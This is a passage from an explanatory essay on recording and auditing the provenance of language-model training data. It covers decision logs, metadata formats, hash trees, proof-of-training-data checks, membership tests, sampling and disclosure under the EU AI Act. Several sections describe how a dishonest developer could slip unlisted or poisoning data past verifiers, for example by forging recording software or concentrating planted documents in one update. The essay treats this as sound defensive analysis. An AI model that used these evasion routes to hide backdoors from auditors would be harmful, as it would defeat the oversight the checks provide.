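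The contents of the corpus matter more for tracing a model's behaviour, because a text affects the model in the same way whatever the developer's motive for including it. The developer's reasons for its choices matter more for deciding whether it was careless and for predicting what it will do with its next corpus. The record should therefore include both, and state the reasons in a form that someone could check, unlike "We removed low-quality pages", which is almost impossible to disprove.

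*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) gives a much better explanation. Its team had removed near-copies within each Common Crawl snapshot, leaving 20 trillion tokens, and then tried four ways of removing duplicates across all snapshots. These would have removed between 71.5% and 85% of the tokens, and none produced better models than skipping this step, so the team used none of them. An outsider could repeat this comparison, but a published article can't show whether the team made its decision before or after seeing the results. A dated log would help show that.

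### Logging decisions as they happen

A team could write most of this log automatically, in five steps:

1. Before adding or changing a filter, someone writes a short entry with the problem, the proposed rule, the alternatives, the expected effect and the name of the person responsible.
2. The software adds the code version, the settings file and hashes of the input files. It refuses to start if the entry is blank.
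3. For each document it rejects, the filter saves the identifier and the number of the rule.
4. The software keeps a random sample of rejected documents in full and tests the sample against every rule.
5. The team compares the result with what it expected and adds the comparison to the entry. Later changes get new entries, and the old ones stay.

The sample in step 4 is necessary because filters usually run one after another. Suppose 300 of 1,000 pages are too short, 200 contain too many symbols, and 150 have both problems. If the length filter runs first, the log will show 300 pages removed for length and only 50 for symbols. An auditor might conclude that the symbol filter hardly matters, although it would remove 200 pages if the developer dropped the length filter.

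Software can record what people did, but they have to explain why. Padovani and colleagues plan for their tool to save every command a developer types, with its output and any changes to the code. This would catch improvised changes that nobody thought to write down. Even if a text box for the reason is required, people may write things like "improves quality". BioSample's experience suggests that someone should read a sample of the entries and send back the useless ones.

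The log should also record the actual order of the training data, not just the program and random seed that were supposed to produce it. *Dolma* (2024) thanks an outside researcher for help with a random number generator bug that affected how the team shuffled its data. An auditor who reran the shuffle with a corrected version of the program would get a different order.

### What existing formats can express

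PROV can describe almost anything in the specification, but it doesn't require any of these fields or provide standard names for most of them. RO-Crate, a method of packaging research files with their metadata, has a more specific format for computer workflows called *Provenance Run Crate*. *Recording provenance of workflow runs with RO-Crate* (2023) reports that six workflow systems support this family of formats. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) uses PROV's vocabulary to add detailed provenance to Croissant.

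Other formats come from software security. A software bill of materials lists a program's components so that users can check them for known vulnerabilities. The two main standards, SPDX and CycloneDX, now cover AI components too. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has agreed on a list of minimum elements for an AI bill of materials. SPDX's *Dataset* page gives its rules for datasets, and *TAIBOM* (2025) compares SPDX and CycloneDX with its own new format.

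| Format | What it can express | What it lacks for this purpose |
|---|---|---|
| PROV | Any chain of files, steps and people, including the procedure a step followed | Required fields, and standard terms for filters and mixtures |
| RO-Crate | Each run of a tool, with its settings, inputs, outputs and software | Reasons, skipped steps, and a compact way to list billions of documents |
| Croissant 1.1 | Licence, hashes of files, and provenance for anything from a dataset to a single value | Mixture weights, training order and checkpoints |
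| SPDX | How someone prepared a dataset, its characteristics and how to access it | Separate licences for documents in the same package |
| CycloneDX | Datasets as components, with hashes and links | Relations between datasets, and what each one was for |
| G7 minimum elements | Origin, processing, synthetic data methods, training techniques and parent models | Hashes of individual documents, mixture weights, order and repetitions |

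Croissant comes closest to covering the document layer. It can record the source of a single label in a table, such as the person or program that wrote it. But this is only recommended, and a valid Croissant file need not include any provenance beyond the names of the dataset's creators. Errors also get through easily, even in the specification. Its opening example has 32-character hashes in the SHA-256 field, although SHA-256 hashes have 64 characters. The hashes may be shortened or come from another hash function, but a length check would reject them.

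RO-Crate covers most of the transformation layer. It separates the plan for a workflow from what happened when someone ran it, which is the distinction an auditor needs. But its guidance is to leave skipped steps out of the record of the run. A skipped safety filter may be the most important event of the run for an audit, so developers should add an explicit entry for it.

The bills of materials suit their original purpose better than they suit recording the provenance of a training run. The G7 list's ten elements for each dataset include a hash of the dataset file, which would show that someone had changed the corpus but not which of its 15 billion documents had changed. SPDX requires exactly one declared licence and one concluded licence for each dataset package. That works for a dataset from a single publisher but not for a web crawl, unless the developer splits it into many packages.

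SPDX's dataset rules cover preparation and other characteristics, so TAIBOM's criticism that SPDX treats data as static files and lacks a proper structure for datasets seems too harsh. TAIBOM's creators are also promoting an alternative, though their format fills a gap by linking each dataset to the training settings and the finished system. Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, extend CycloneDX with a field for the sources of training data and their access conditions. They tested the extension on a small model for predicting cancer outcomes, so the test shows little about how it would work for a web corpus.

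None of these formats has standard fields for the order of the data, the number of repetitions or the reasons for decisions. A developer could combine Croissant for the documents with RO-Crate for the processing steps, since both work with PROV, and add a separate file for the training run. Getting people to use the formats may be harder than improving them. The G7 elements are voluntary, and *AIBoMGen* (2026) reports that few organisations use bills of materials for AI, partly because the tools are immature and the standards are not always compatible.

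### A small case from medicine

*Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (Imanov, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a complete record for models that process clinical notes. The system, TeMLM, has eight types of event, each with a short list of required details: extraction, removal of personal details, text normalisation, labelling, splitting the data, training, evaluation and release. For the removal of personal details, a team must record the version of the method, the patterns it searched for, how many notes were checked by hand, and a hash of the result.

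Imanov and colleagues demonstrate the system on 498,000 synthetic clinical notes, but its fields don't quite fit this example. None of the eight events covers generating text, so the record would have to start with an "extraction" from a source that never existed. They also suggest starting from an existing medical model, but the required details for training don't include the parent model, which an auditor would need to find the earlier training data.

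The example also shows why a record should define its measurements. One table gives 6.2% as the share of training notes with a near-copy in the other parts of the dataset, which would be about 21,600 notes. Another gives it as the share of test notes that resemble other notes, which would be about 4,600. Imanov and colleagues present these figures only as illustrations, but a real record with the same ambiguity would be hard to use.

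TeMLM measures how complete the documentation is as the percentage of required fields that have an entry. Imanov and colleagues recommend releasing a model only at 100%, and listing any missing fields alongside the score. As in BioSample, though, a field that contains "not collected" would count as complete, so a record could score 100% without containing all the required information.

Hospitals can't publish patients' notes, so the proposal has two versions of the record. The private version stays in the institution and contains the detailed logs and, where the rules allow, samples of the notes. The public version contains hashes, summary statistics and a log of the processing steps. An outsider could use it to see the steps and settings the team reports, and to run the same steps on another hospital's notes.

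## How could an auditor check the record, and who should see it?

A provenance record can look complete and still be false. Suppose the town council complains that a model gives the old height of its flood wall. The developer could respond by deleting the council's page from the record. It could also have listed the corrected page while training on the old one, or trained on the page without ever listing it. To rule these out, an auditor has to check that nobody has altered the record since a known date, that it matches the data the developer used, and that it leaves nothing out. Cryptography can easily reveal alterations, but it is much harder to establish that the record is true and complete, and the practical methods for doing so provide only probabilistic evidence.

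### Hash trees

A hash tree, or Merkle tree, condenses the content hashes of a whole corpus into one hash, called the root. For a corpus of four documents, A to D, the developer hashes each document, then hashes the results for A and B together and does the same for C and D. Hashing those two results together gives the root. A change to any document changes the root, so a developer who deposits the root with an outside body before training cannot later alter the list of hashes undetected.

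The developer can also prove that one document is on the list without showing the others. For document C, the developer supplies the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The auditor hashes their own copy of C, combines the result with the two supplied hashes in order, and checks that the final hash matches the deposited root. Doubling the corpus adds only one hash to the proof. For 15 billion documents, a proof needs 34 hashes of 32 bytes each, or about 1.1 KB.

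Proving that a document is not on the list takes more preparation. If the developer sorts the documents by hash, it can show the auditor the two neighbouring entries that the missing hash would fall between. Someone also has to confirm once that the whole list is sorted. Even then, the proof only rules out an exact copy.

Hashes can leak information too, since anyone who sees the hash of a short or predictable text can test guesses against it. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes the common remedy of hashing the data together with a secret random number. But the council would then need the developer's help to look for its page.

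A developer could deposit the root of one corpus and train on another, so *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* goes too far when it states that the root binds a developer to "the exact dataset used". The article acknowledges that such tools establish the integrity of a record but not the correctness of the training.

### Comparing the record with the training run

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) called this problem "proof of training data". They propose that the developer give a verifier the training data in order, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints. Repeating the whole run would take too much computation, and even a faithful repeat would end with slightly different parameters because of small variations in how the hardware calculates. They therefore combine several partial checks.

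One is to retrain a segment. The verifier loads a checkpoint, trains on the data listed for the next stretch and compares the result with the developer's next checkpoint:

error = distance between the two results / average distance moved from the starting checkpoint

If the parameters moved 10 units in both runs and ended 0.1 units apart, the error is 1%. Repeat runs on only the listed data show how much error to tolerate. Unlisted data in the segment would change where the parameters end up and raise the error.

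A check that needs less computation uses models' tendency to briefly fit their most recent training data better than other text. The verifier scores a document by subtracting the model's loss on it from the average loss on documents held out of training. If these losses are 2.8 and 3.0, the score is 0.2. The score should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the document. On a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, this test could distinguish accurately reported segments of training from ones in which the developer had skipped as little as 5% of the listed data.

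A dishonest developer might also search for a false dataset that would lead to the same final model. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues calculate the starting parameters and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset. Changing one character of the dataset then produces a completely different order, which would no longer fit the checkpoints.

The method's main weakness is unlisted data. The memorisation test can't find it, because the verifier doesn't know which texts to test. Retraining did reveal a segment to which the team had added 5% unlisted computer code, but a verifier has to pick the right segment to retrain. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would go undetected, so the method can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers). It also doesn't cover reinforcement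 learning, a part of post-training that can change a model's values, because the data doesn't exist in advance.

### Later methods and their costs

Later researchers have worked out more precisely how likely a verifier is to catch a false record. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, had the trainer commit to its checkpoints with a hash tree, then reran randomly chosen segments. If a share s of the segments is fake and the verifier checks k of them, the chance that the run passes is at most

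(1 − s)ᵏ

If 10% of the segments are fake, checking ten segments should miss no more than 35% of dishonest runs. In the team's tests, 31% to 49% passed, partly because of unlucky draws. Checking 29 segments would lower the limit to 5%. But if the trainer altered only one segment, the chance of catching it was between 1.5% and 12%.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether a developer's training logs could expose a fake run. They built false logs by copying genuine statistics and adding a little noise, and none of their statistical detectors did much better than chance. An auditor should therefore give little weight to logs that the developer could have made up, even if they look realistic.

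*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a more practical system. At every update, the software records a hash of the training batch and a compact summary of the parameters. It also replays 1% of the updates, chosen so that the trainer can't predict which. An outsider can then check whether the training data included a particular text. The system almost always caught unlisted data in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model.

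Those tests spread the unlisted data evenly over the run. If a developer hid 250 documents in 250 different updates, an auditor's chance of replaying at least one of them would be 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92%. If all 250 were in the same update, the chance would be 1%, though the documents might then have less effect on the model.

The guarantee also depends on a program that runs on the trainer's own machines. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the trainer can't forge its behaviour. That protection may be good enough for a public leaderboard of research models, which is one of their aims, but a company with billions of dollars at stake would have more reason to try to break it.

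A zero-knowledge proof avoids this assumption. It lets a developer prove, without revealing the data, that a calculation used the data they committed to. But these proofs take a long time to generate. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one step of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. If the ratio of proving time to training time were the same for pretraining, proving the 56-day run for Olmo 3 would take about 150 years on the same hardware. Special processors that certify which code they ran are much faster, but the auditor then has to trust the manufacturer.

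| Method | Largest model tested | Reported cost | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 1 billion parameters | 1.3% of training compute when testing 1% of the data, plus any retraining | Small amounts of unlisted data escape |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 500,000 | 1.5 to 2.3 times a full retraining, mostly for the verifier's own reference run | One altered segment usually escapes |
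| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion | Up to 19% more training time and 11% more memory | The trainer forges the recording software |
| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning | 13 billion | About 1,000 times as long as the training step | The proof is sound, but the description of the data is false |

The weakness in the last row applies to every method in the table. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) argues that verifying training is of little use without credible claims about the data. A perfect proof could show that a model was trained on a certain text, but not that the text came from the listed website or that its owner granted the listed licence. Unlisted data can also enter through synthetic text, if the model that wrote it was trained on a secret corpus. The auditor also has to confirm that the verified run produced the model now in use. Nguyen and colleagues admit that a trainer could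 pass their checks with segments from one run and submit the model from another.

### Testing the finished model

If the developer won't share its checkpoints, an auditor can still look for statistical signs in the model's behaviour. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, split a document into chunks, score how well the model predicts each one, and combine the scores in a way that lets a few revealing passages count heavily. They then compare the document with others that were definitely not in the training data:

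p = (1 + number of absent documents that score at least as high) / (1 + number of absent documents)

With 99 absent documents, a suspect document that scores higher than all of them gets a p-value of 0.01. For a list of suspects, the method can also limit the expected share of accusations that are false to, say, 10%, which would matter to a publisher that takes its list to court.

The guarantee holds only if the comparison documents, which are absent from the corpus, resemble the suspect documents that are also absent. Near-copies can break this condition, because the corpus may contain near-copies of an absent suspect document but not of the comparison documents. Suitable comparison documents are also hard to find without the developer's help. *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (2025) recommends that developers set aside some data and never train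 on it. This would be a very small burden for them.

Outsiders can also estimate a corpus's composition. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *LLMSurgeon*, had models write text from neutral prompts, sorted the text with a classifier, and corrected for the classifier's known mistakes. They then measured how much the estimated mixture overlapped with the real one. For example, if a corpus is 60% web pages and 40% code, an estimate of 70% and 30% has an overlap of 90%. The overlap was 79–95% with six broad categories, 62–66% with 17 categories, and 30% with 87 programming languages.

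An auditor could use this to challenge a developer that greatly understated its use of code. It would not help with a source that makes up well under 1% of the mix, as Wikipedia did in Olmo 3. Luo and colleagues also note that post-training can distort what a model writes, so the estimate may be less accurate for a finished assistant.

### How many documents to check

An auditor with access to the corpus can check individual entries by recalculating the hash, finding the capture in Common Crawl and rerunning the filters. Nobody can do this by hand for 15 billion documents, but a small random sample is enough to estimate the error rate. If 1% of the entries are wrong, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of them, however large the corpus is.

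A clean sample is less reassuring than it sounds, because 1% of 15 billion is 150 million documents. It also says almost nothing about rare sources. Suppose an auditor is looking for any of 250 particular documents, roughly the number that can be enough to implant a behaviour. The chance of finding at least one in a million random draws is

1 − (1 − 250/15,000,000,000)¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1.7%

The auditor would need to draw about 180 million documents at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the rare ones. A search index can find them within seconds if the auditor knows some of their wording. Audits for rare sources therefore need search, while random samples are better for estimating how often the record is wrong. Neither method works well for a planted document whose wording the auditor doesn't know.

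The auditor should choose the sample after the developer has deposited the root, so that the developer can't tidy up the chosen entries first. It also makes sense to sample each source separately. Kreutzer and colleagues found almost unusable collections in small languages that a sample of the whole corpus would have barely included.

Sampling from the record can only test the entries that are in it. To look for omissions, the auditor has to take random batches from the training run and look up each text in the record. The batches must come from a run that the auditor has verified, for instance by replaying the updates. Otherwise the developer could supply batches that match the record.

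### Levels of disclosure

How much of this an auditor can do depends on what the developer discloses. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, distinguish several levels, which answer different questions:

| Level | What an outsider gets | What it can help establish |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Written information about the data and about who supplied, licensed and labeled it | Composition, if the outsider trusts the developer |
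| Membership queries | A yes or no for a given document | Membership |
| Subset access | Samples or selected parts of the data | Composition, if the outsider chooses the sample |
| Full data access | All the data for one or more stages of development | Membership and composition |

None of these levels is enough to establish causation. Zhang and colleagues found that even an outsider with all the data needs to know at least the type of network, and the most accurate methods also require checkpoints and training settings.

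Shen and colleagues argue that current transparency laws fall short in three ways. One, which they call the specification gap, is that the required disclosures can't achieve the laws' stated goals. For example, someone needs membership queries to find out whether a model was trained on their personal information, but no current policy requires developers to answer them, and the EU and California ask mainly for descriptions.

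The enforcement gap is the lack of any way to make developers comply or to check what they disclose. Shen and colleagues compare this with American food labels. In 1994, the Food and Drug Administration found in random samples that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet regulators later stopped this kind of sampling. California's AB 2013 seems likely to have similar trouble because it names no enforcement agency. Penalties under the state's unfair competition law are at most $2,500 per violation, which is trivial for a large developer unless a court counts many violations.

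The impact gap means that accurate information changes nothing. Most people will not read a long list of data sources, and if every good model trains on mostly the same web pages, users have no alternative to switch to. Labels can even backfire. After the US required food companies to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because over-reporting was less risky for companies than leaving it out. A developer could similarly hide its important sources among thousands it barely used. An auditor could detect this from the number of times the model was trained on each document, but not from hash trees.

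Shen and colleagues therefore want disclosure to serve journalists, academics and non-profit groups who can interpret it for others. This is a good reason to design the record for a few skilled readers as well as the public.

### Objections to disclosure

Developers' strongest objection is that their data is a trade secret. This is most convincing for mixture weights and filter rules, which take a lot of experimentation to find and which a rival could copy quickly. It is much weaker for membership queries, because telling the council whether its page is in the corpus reveals almost nothing about the weights or rules. A rival could reconstruct the list of sources from millions of automated queries, but the developer could prevent this by limiting how many queries each person can make.

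Privacy is a good reason not to publish a whole corpus. Web pages contain names, addresses and medical histories, and publication would keep those pages available even after their authors had deleted them. Someone who asks about a text they already hold learns less, but could still learn something private about whoever wrote it. Researchers already handle similar risks with health records through controlled-access repositories.

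Copyright liability explains much of developers' reluctance to disclose their training data. Shen and colleagues note that complying with a transparency law can expose a developer to lawsuits, which may cost more than the penalty for staying silent. This is a poor argument for secrecy, because secrecy would protect developers most when the claims against them are valid, but it does mean that weak penalties probably won't persuade developers to disclose. Courts can also order access. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, according to Shen and colleagues, a US court allowed data owners to inspect training data for unauthorised use.

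Disclosure can also create security risks. An attacker could use a list of sources and crawl dates to choose which websites to tamper with before the next crawl, and spammers could use published filter rules to get past the filters. Even a list of removed items can lead people to illegal images, as the withdrawal of LAION-5B showed. These are reasons to withhold some details from the public, but not from an auditor who can keep them secure.

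### Tiered access

Tiered access would answer most of these objections. The public could see the root of the hash tree, the totals for each kind of source and the names of the Common Crawl snapshots, and could submit a limited number of membership queries. Approved auditors could search the full corpus, draw random samples and read the filter logs under a duty of confidentiality. A smaller group could use the checkpoints to rerun parts of training.

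The reruns can take place on computers other than the auditor's own. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes sending the training transcript to a data center that both sides trust, which would rerun parts of it. Choi and colleagues similarly suggest that the developer hand over only hashes and supply the data itself on a secure cluster. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds checks that the transcript is plausible, such as whether the model improved during training at the rate expected from known trends, which would make it harder to invent a training history.

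The drawback of tiered access is that the public must trust people who have seen evidence that nobody else can check. A developer that chose its own auditors would have the conflict of interest that Fišar and colleagues warned about, so an independent body should approve them. Auditors should also be free to publish their conclusions even when they can't publish the data. The American Economic Association's outside replicators, who report to the data editor and not to the authors, offer a model. No comparable scheme seems to exist yet for the pretraining corpora of commercial language models.

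### What the EU's AI Office can demand

The EU's AI Office may be the outside body best placed to get this access. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, which is separate from the public summary and far more detailed. It must cover where the training data came from, how the developer obtained and selected it, the number of data points, and curation methods such as cleaning and filtering. Developers of open models are exempt unless their model poses a "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models.

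Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission, which includes the AI Office, can request this documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that isn't enough, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this and can request access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. A developer that refuses or supplies misleading information risks the same fines as for other breaches.

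The Act doesn't explicitly give the AI Office a right to copy a training corpus. Its phrase "any additional information" could arguably cover samples or searches, but only where the Office needs them to assess compliance with the Act. Finding out why a model favours one political party would not obviously qualify, unless the Office treated that bias as a systemic risk.

The AI Office is reportedly investigating compliance with the rules on public summaries, but it isn't publicly known whether the office has demanded any training data. The Act doesn't specifically require developers to deposit a hash root or keep their checkpoints, so the office will have to ask them in advance to do both if it wants to verify a training run later.
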